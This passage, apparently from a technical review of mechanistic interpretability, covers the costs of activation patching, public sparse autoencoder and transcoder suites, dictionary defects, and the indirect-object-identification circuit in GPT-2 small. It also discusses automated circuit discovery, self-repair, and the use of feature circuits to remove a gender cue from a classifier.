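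Suppose a GPU runs ten forward passes a second. Patching every component once, at all positions together, takes 23 seconds. Patching every neuron takes 6.7 hours, and every feature 11.8 hours. The feature search can be much shorter, since patching a feature has no effect if its activation is the same on both prompts. Li and Subramani found between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example whose activations differed, and patching only those would take 18 to 52 minutes. But a search for interactions has to test pairs. Testing all 27,261 pairs of components takes 45 minutes, while testing all pairs among 10,700 features takes 66 days. Feature work therefore depends heavily on attribution scores, which have the errors described in the previous section.

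The counts also affect how the results can be interpreted. The top tenth of the components contains 23 entries, which one person can study in detail, though one entry may be a whole MLP block of 9,216 neurons. The top tenth of the features that differ contains 1,070 to 3,110, too many labels to test by hand. Searching over features also produces more false positives. If one unit in a thousand passes the threshold by accident, a search over components yields about one false positive in every four searches, while a search over the differing features yields 11 to 31 each time. A feature circuit therefore needs to be confirmed on a second set of prompts.

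### What researchers can download

Google DeepMind has released the most comprehensive dictionary suites. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, and McDougall and colleagues describe its successor for Gemma 3. The table lists the main public sets, with widths in features per dictionary.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream at every layer; transcoders for 2B only | 16k and 65k (2B), 16k and 131k (9B); up to 1M at a few layers |
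| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Residual-stream SAEs at three layers | 131k |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and chat versions | SAEs on the same three sites and transcoders at every layer | 16k and 262k; residual-stream SAEs up to 1M at four layers |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Cross-layer transcoders | 262k and 524k |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | SAEs, including on MLP outputs | 8 times the stream's dimensions |
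| Sets for circuit-tracer | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | Transcoders at every layer | Varies |
| Sets for circuit-tracer | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer transcoders | Varies |

Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several layers at once. They cover four layers of each model. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) provides skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear map from the MLP block's input to its output, so the features only have to account for the nonlinear part. Qwen-Scope, a suite for Qwen models, followed in May 2026.

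Few academic groups could pay for such suites. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different sparsity, and trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. An SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activation vectors on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. The whole project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Activations from a single site in the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes per 8 billion tokens, and the project's stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes in total. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much, and over 1 trillion trained parameters.

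Cross-layer transcoders exist only for small models because their number of parameters grows with the square of the model's number of layers, and so does the computation unless the code exploits sparsity.

Even popular models can lack public transcoders or SAEs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its authors knew of no public transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Pythia-70M. For Gemma-2-2B, they had to pick transcoders by hand for each layer because there was no standard set and their library couldn't load the transcoders. They aimed for about 100 active features per token, and their choices for the first 11 layers ranged from 70 to 115. Li and Subramani studied features in only one of their five models, mainly because the other four would have required training over a hundred SAEs.

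### Circuit-tracer

Most of these dictionaries come without a way to find circuits, so Hanna and colleagues wrote circuit-tracer for transcoders. The user loads a model with a transcoder for each MLP block and enters a single prompt. The program takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, and computes an attribution graph for them. It then removes the least influential nodes and edges. The user inspects the remaining features, groups similar ones and names the groups by hand. To test the explanation, the user specifies a layer, position, feature number and new activation, and runs the model again.

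This workflow needs no counterfactual prompt, so once the transcoders exist, it is easier to start than component patching. However, each graph describes only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to combine the graphs of several prompts into one mechanism. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The tool handles models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work on feature circuits stopped at 2 billion. People without a GPU can trace circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B on the website Neuronpedia, which also supplies labels written by a language model.

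Wider dictionaries give more detail but take more compute. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,000 features for finding features linked to a behaviour, but suggests transcoders with 16,000 for circuit work, especially in large models. The DeepMind team also says it has given fundamental SAE research a lower priority, so outside researchers can't count on a third suite.

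### From base models to fine-tuned ones

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by training it further, which changes the weights. Researchers then have to rerun component experiments, since a head may have acquired a different role, but they don't need to build new tools for them. A dictionary trained on the base model may no longer fit the chat model's activations.

In the Gemma 2 suite, Lieberum and colleagues trained separate chat SAEs for only three layers of the 9B model. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues provide a chat version of every dictionary, made by fine-tuning the base dictionary on responses that the chat models generated to prompts from two public datasets. Starting from the base dictionary makes it easier to compare features before and after chat training. An earlier DeepMind study, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane and colleagues,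 2024), had indicated that few features need replacing in such a transfer. But as the "usually" in its title implies, transfer can fail. A researcher who has fine-tuned Gemma 3 on medical records, for example, has no matching dictionary and must measure the error of the published one before relying on it.

### Defects in dictionaries

A dictionary's error can vary widely between layers of the same model. On Li and Subramani's prompts, the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. They kept the error fixed during their interventions, so no feature edit at layer 22 could change that 53%. In Gemma 2, as in Pythia-70M, errors do more harm in the residual stream than at attention or MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because a single block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is small relative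 to the whole stream. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

Some features are dead, meaning they never activate on a large sample of text. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found about 2% dead features in a dictionary of 1 million and about 65% in one of 34 million, so a dictionary can have far fewer usable units than its stated width. Other features are active too often. In the hundreds of SAEs that Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. The features with the largest share of activation were also harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others. These features are likely to rank high in an attribution search, so an average interpretability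 score makes a dictionary look better than it will be in use. Requiring fewer features to be active at once may not help, since in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture for GPT-2 small, sparser SAEs had more of their activation concentrated in a few features. McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent features directly during training and eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

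Widening a dictionary can cause splitting, in which one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. A feature for names might become separate features for male and female names, and ablating one of them would then remove only part of what the original represented. Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues, in *A is for Absorption*, found features that seem to detect words beginning with a certain letter but don't activate on some of those words. On those words, a more specific feature, such as one for the word "short", represents the first letter instead. Ablating the "begins with S" feature would therefore not remove the first-letter information for "short", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model identifies that letter by other means. Sparsity training favors absorption because one feature activates instead of two. To reduce absorption, Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka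 training, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on its own, which helps keep general features general.

A dictionary also depends on the random seed used to train it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that those trained with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Song and colleagues replied in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that much of this disagreement is avoidable. With a suitable architecture, they reached a consistency score of 0.80, where 1 means the two dictionaries match perfectly. Gemma Scope 2 includes some dictionaries trained with more than one seed, so researchers can check whether a finding holds across seeds.

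### Are features canonical units?

Splitting and variation between seeds raise the question of whether there is a correct set of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that there is not. When they moved features from a wider SAE into a narrower one, some improved the reconstruction, so the narrower SAE had missed something. But the features of wide SAEs are not elementary. When they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an existing one, many directions broke down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, combined directions for scientists, Germany and famous people.

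Zhang and Wang, by contrast, assume in their criteria for a good dictionary that each layer has an ideal number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer features must leave out some concepts or make them share a feature, while one with more must contain dead or redundant features. Neither side has shown how to determine the ideal number for a real model, and tests by Leask and colleagues suggest that it may not exist. Leask and colleagues propose that practitioners choose whatever width suits their task, and the DeepMind team's different recommendations for behaviours and circuits amount to the same policy.

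The dispute affects claims about features more than the results of interventions. If removing a direction changes the model's answer, that result holds even if another dictionary lacks the direction. The claims at risk are that a circuit contains all the relevant features, that it has a certain number of them, or that a particular feature is *the* model's representation of Einstein. Heads and neurons don't have this problem because they are the same for everyone who studies the model. Gemma-2-2B, for example, has 208 heads. In some comparisons, neurons also work about as well as SAE features.

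### Training a model to be sparse

One can also avoid a separate dictionary by training a transformer whose own units are easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) by forcing most of the model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed every unit the model could do without. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same training loss. Many of the neurons and residual-stream coordinates in the sparse models' circuits corresponded to recognisable concepts. Because these units are part of the model itself, there is no reconstruction error.

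Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They have not managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A circuit found in a sparse model explains that model, not the existing dense models people use. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two kinds of model, but the results are preliminary.

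## Experiments that patch heads and blocks

In 2022, Wang and colleagues mapped the best-known circuit of attention heads, which performs the IOI task in GPT-2 small. A person could solve the running prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", by listing the names (Mary, John, John), crossing out any that occurs twice and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues found heads that together carry out roughly this procedure. They worked backwards from the logits, asking at each stage which earlier heads influenced the ones they had just found.

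### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the logits directly or through other heads. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) through a chosen input of a later component (the receiver). Suppose the sender is head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) and the receiver is the query of head 9.9. The researcher needs the original prompt and a copy with three unrelated names, such as Anna, Paul and Carl.

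1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give head 8.6 its output from the other prompt and hold all other heads at their stored outputs. Recompute the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps, and record the query that head 9.9 would now form.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only the query of head 9.9 with the recorded one, and let everything after it run normally. The fall in the logit difference is the effect of this path.

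Because the other heads stay frozen in step 2, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. The procedure takes four forward passes, and Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the idea to any number of paths, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

### The heads and their roles

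With the logits as the receiver, patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. At the final "to", the first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit and then the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called these three heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, possibly because this limits the loss when the model is wrong.

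The next stage used the name movers' queries as receivers and identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Using the values of those four heads as receivers then identified heads that act at the second "John". The finished circuit has seven groups of heads.

| Group | Heads | Attention in the running prompt | Role |
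|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record at "went" that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | From "to" to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
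| Name movers | 3 | From "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | From "to", mostly to one or both names | Replace the name movers if someone ablates them |

These 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144, but most of them matter at only one or two token positions. The circuit therefore includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

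The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first stood. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which they had reversed the order of the first two names, changed the names themselves, or both. The resulting logit differences fit a simple formula with an average error of 7% of the original value:

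$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the position information is intact and −1 if it is reversed. $T$ is 1 if the name information is intact, 0 if it points to an unrelated name and −1 if it points to the other name. Position affects the result more than twice as much as the name does. Reversing both gave −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

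### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues also tried a circuit with half as many heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's. The smaller circuit left out the negative and backup name movers, among other heads.

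They therefore added a test of completeness. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit with just one would be perfectly faithful but would miss half of the explanation. The omission shows up if one ablates that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, because the model carries on and the circuit fails. So for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit $C$,

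$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small, where $F$ is the average logit difference and $M$ is the full model. The 26-head circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or one of the seven groups, and the simpler circuit failed. But a search that built up $K$ head by head to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the two circuits did about equally badly on it. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

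The minimality test checks whether every head belongs in the circuit. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads to ablate first, so that removing that head would then make a difference. Removing each of the 26 heads this way changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should make it choose the wrong one more often. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the correct one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence used "John" instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without a circuit.

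The circuit doesn't cover the MLP blocks. Ablating any single block except the first left task performance largely intact, but ablating all the later ones together destroyed it.

### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021. If a text contains "John went" and later "John", an induction head raises the probability of "went". It depends on a previous token head, which writes into the residual stream at "went" that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", the induction head uses this information to attend to "went" and copy it. This was an early example of two heads in different layers working as a unit. Researchers can test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the meaning of the text can't help predict the next token.

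Induction heads usually copy tokens, but copying "went" would be useless in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as information about position. When they replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences that had different position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. It fell by less than 8% as much when the replacement outputs came from sentences with another name in the same position. A head's usual behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to its role in a particular task.

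### Automating the search

Searching for a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, mainly because there are so many connections between components. Each head has three inputs (query, key and value), and each input receives the output of every earlier component. GPT-2 small has 31,320 connections into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits, or 32,491 in all.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and moves towards the input. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value on the edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

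$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

where $G$ is the full model, $H$ the circuit so far, $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without that edge, and $\tau$ a threshold that the user picks. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. At ten passes a second, GPT-2 small would take up to 54 minutes.

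Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on IOI. Using the logit difference as its measure, it missed the negative name movers, because deleting them improves the score. Using the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

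Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate tests with the gradient estimate described earlier. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimated effect on a loss $L$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and the gradient is the one at the input of $v$. As with single units, three passes are enough to score every edge in the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, kept the highest-scoring edges and compared them with circuits that people had found by hand. EAP matched those circuits better than ACDC on average over three tasks, even though its scores were poor estimates. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patching. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to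 discard most edges and then running ACDC on the remainder.

Matching a published circuit was a lenient test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) instead measured how much of GPT-2 small's performance the circuits retained. On subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), the circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) retained none of that performance until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task requires. It had also selected many heads with no incoming edges, which drop out of the circuit.

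Hanna and colleagues' own version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients over five blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings, so in theory it takes five times as long as EAP. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On IOI, however, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG ranked the few most important edges better than EAP did, though its estimates over all edges were not consistently more accurate.

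### What a circuit of heads leaves unexplained

For IOI, the circuit shows where information moves and in what order. Some heads detect the repetition at the second "John", others carry the result to the final "to", and the name movers then choose a name. Like any result about whole heads, this doesn't show what the vectors represent. The Mamba study, which applied such methods to a different kind of network, calls this the major downside of the automated methods. Wang and colleagues could separate position from name only because they had guessed both possibilities and constructed sentences to test them. They still don't know exactly how the position signal encodes position, and they couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Later researchers used learned features to study these heads and answer such questions.

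### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers they had found, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail at the task. Eight heads that had contributed little before made up for much of the loss, and head 10.7, normally a negative name mover, began to increase the logit difference in favour of the correct name.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks with backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. The effect also occurs outside IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much ablating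 the head lowers that logit. If a head contributes 2 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later components have made up the other 1.5. On a million tokens of ordinary text, Pythia-1B partly repaired the loss of many heads in its later layers, and the pattern held across model sizes and families.

An ablation can therefore make an important head look unimportant. The usual remedy is to measure direct effects with all other heads frozen, as path patching does, so that later heads can't change their output in response. Researchers first found the name movers this way, but the method doesn't reveal the backup heads, whose effect appears only once the main heads are ablated.

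The negative name movers account for part of the repair. They lower the logits of names that earlier heads have already promoted, so removing the name movers leaves them less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in IOI to heads 10.7 and 11.10. The backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

### Different ablations, different scores

Faithfulness depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

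- the size of the units;
- whether to replace a unit's whole output, one edge or a complete path;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it in a corrupted run;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

A comparison of seven well-known studies found that no two made the same six choices. Wang and colleagues specified the connections between heads in the IOI circuit but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. This leaves every connection among the 26 heads open, including those that the circuit diagram omits. Restoring the circuit's clean values in a corrupted run has a similar flaw, because clean information can flow through connections outside the circuit.

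When Miller and colleagues varied these choices on existing circuits, the scores often changed considerably. This contradicts Hanna and colleagues, who expected mean ablation to give much the same results as patching in corrupted values. The choice also mattered when Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. ACDC did poorly with corrupted values, the method they generally prefer, but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

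Miller and colleagues think the ablation helps define the task, and they don't conclude that any one ablation is correct. For example, the circuit would have an easier task with averages over ordinary IOI sentences than with Wang and colleagues' averages over unrelated names. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

### Heads that serve several tasks

Tasks that share heads often connect them differently, so shared heads are not enough to show that the model solves the tasks in the same way. Hanna and colleagues tested whether it does by running the circuit for one task on another. They also measured overlap, as the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits. Every pair of tasks had an overlap of at least 0.25, even pairs as unrelated as gender bias and arithmetic comparison. The overlap in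 edges was much lower, often between 0.05 and 0.15.

Moderate overlap between two circuits predicted little about how well each would perform the other's task. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the one for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems") had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit retained 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit retained only 20% on categories, partly because the category circuit is much larger. Hanna and colleagues advise testing whether circuits work on each other's tasks instead of counting shared parts. Experiments from 2026 examine more directly how consistent and task-specific component circuits are.

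### Tracing signals between heads without a dictionary

Some recent methods try to recover what heads communicate without patching and without training a dictionary. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a head's QK matrix as a sum of simple parts. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

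$$s_{ij} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_j)$$

up to the usual scaling. Each $k$ pairs a direction $u_k$ that the head reads at the query with a direction $v_k$ that it reads at the key, and $\sigma_k$ sets the pair's weight. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. With terms of 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, for example, the last four add up to −1, so only the 5 remains. In practice, 20 or fewer pairs usually remained, often just two or three. They then check which earlier heads write along those few directions. Almost every earlier head writes something that a later head can read, so without this filter the trace would include nearly all of them.

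The whole trace takes one forward pass. It needs no counterfactual prompts, and since nothing is removed from the model, self-repair can't distort it.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, by a team that includes Franco and Crovella, presents a later method called ACC++. For a head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components and projects each output onto each of the head's directions. Each projection is a candidate signal. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation for that attention, and ACC++ repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them.

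Using the actual attention weights produced much smaller circuits than the earlier method, ACC, did. For IOI in Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components and 7,086 edges to 87 components and 215 edges. In GPT-2 small, it shrank from 205 components and 639 edges to 85 components and 154 edges.

Since the signals are directions, a language model can label them from the texts where they are strongest, as it would label SAE features. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its label passed a second check significantly more often on these texts than on random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the three models. The test only separates signals from noise. A signal explains why a head attends to a token, but not what the head copies from that token.

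The circuits differ between prompts, and averaging over prompts would hide these differences. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits depend on the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's are more sensitive to small changes in wording. In a comparison of four languages, the same components reappeared but often received different signals, so a circuit described only by its heads would have looked more universal across languages than it was.

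UNPACK divides credit for the answer among components and also traces the connections between them. Chen and colleagues checked it against three links in the IOI circuit. S-inhibition heads were among the strongest contributors to the name movers' queries in every trace. Duplicate token and induction heads contributed to the S-inhibition heads' values in at least 95% of traces, and previous token heads contributed to the induction heads' keys in 98%. But UNPACK also ranked duplicate token heads as the main contributors to the induction heads' queries, whereas Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the answer when they patched paths into those queries. Both results could be right, because a head can help form a query without the answer depending on that contribution. Chen and colleagues recommend UNPACK as a complement to intervention, since it describes what the model computed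 on a prompt but can't show what would have happened otherwise.

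## Experiments that patch learned features

Researchers have applied the same interventions to features to find out what information the heads carry and which cues a model uses. They first used SAEs and transcoders, and from 2025 also cross-layer transcoders.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. For example, "The girl that the teacher sees" should continue with "has", and "The girls that the teacher sees" with "have". The noun nearest to the verb, "teacher", is singular in both, so it doesn't indicate which verb is correct. The pairs covered four structures: a plain subject ("The parents"), a verb inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), a verb after a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like")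 and a verb after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars").

Their method treats every SAE feature and every SAE error, at every token position, as a node in the model's computation.

1. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and store the value of every node.
2. Use integrated gradients, with ten points, to estimate how much the preference between the two verb forms would change if a node took its value from the other sentence.
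3. Average these estimates over all pairs and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between these nodes in a similar way and discard the weak ones.

Suppose a plural-noun feature has activation 0 on "girl" and 4 on "girls", and the log-probability difference between "have" and "has" rises by an average of 0.3 per unit of activation. The estimated effect is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so with a threshold of 0.1 the feature stays in the circuit.

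On new sentences, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 units in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit also destroyed performance, while doing so with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. These node counts make the feature circuits look too small relative to the neuron circuits, because an error node is a whole vector while a neuron is a single number. The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because nodes there mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

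The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail were far less faithful. For sentences with a relative clause before the verb, they raised the threshold until few enough nodes were left to label, 86 in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21.

In both circuits, some features detect the number of the subject and promote matching verb forms. Others detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends, and help move the number information to the end of the clause, where the verb comes. Gemma also has features that track the number of a noun phrase and stay active until the phrase ends. The researchers found the role of clause boundaries without having to suspect it in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues had to suspect the roles of names and positions in IOI.

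Marks and colleagues also searched for circuits without choosing the tasks themselves. An algorithm grouped passages from a large text collection by how Pythia-70M predicts the next token, and they then computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group seemed to be about continuing sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". Its circuit combined different mechanisms, with general features for succession and narrow ones that respond when a token that preceded a 3 earlier in the text appears again. Marks and colleagues consider how to evaluate these automatically found circuits an open problem.

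### Removing an unintended cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used feature circuits to correct a classifier, with a procedure they call SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using the model's activations on short professional biographies. In the training set, all professors were men and all nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

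To apply SHIFT, they computed the circuit behind the classifier's predictions, then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and at the feature's effects on the output. They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's irrelevant to profession, and set these to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, using activations from the edited model.

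The table gives test set accuracies in percent. The gender columns show how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50 is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
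| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Ablating random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Ablating neurons, chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Ablating features, chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
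| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons by hand too, but almost none were interpretable, so they used the test labels to pick the neurons that contributed most to the gender cue, an advantage SHIFT doesn't have. Ablating those neurons still worked poorly because they also helped identify the profession.

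Concept bottleneck probing is a stronger competitor. It trains a classifier on how closely the model's representation of a text matches each concept in a list. In Gemma, it clearly outperformed SHIFT when SHIFT was used without retraining. With retraining, SHIFT beat it by only about 5 percentage points on profession and 6 on the worst group.

Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove cues that nobody has identified in advance. This experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because the people who judged the features had made gender the misleading cue themselves.

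### Connections that hold for every input

Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to build circuits whose connections, unlike those between SAE features on either side of an MLP block, don't depend on the text. Let $d_i$ be the direction that a transcoder feature writes and $e_j$ the direction that a feature in a later layer reads. At the same token position, the first feature directly adds

$$f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

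to the input of the second. Only the activation $f_i(x)$ depends on the prompt. For influences between positions, Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed.

To build a circuit, they start from one feature, find its largest contributors, and repeat the search for each of those, keeping only the strongest paths. They can also multiply $e_j$ by the model's token embeddings to get each token's direct effect on the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects mainly Polish surnames.

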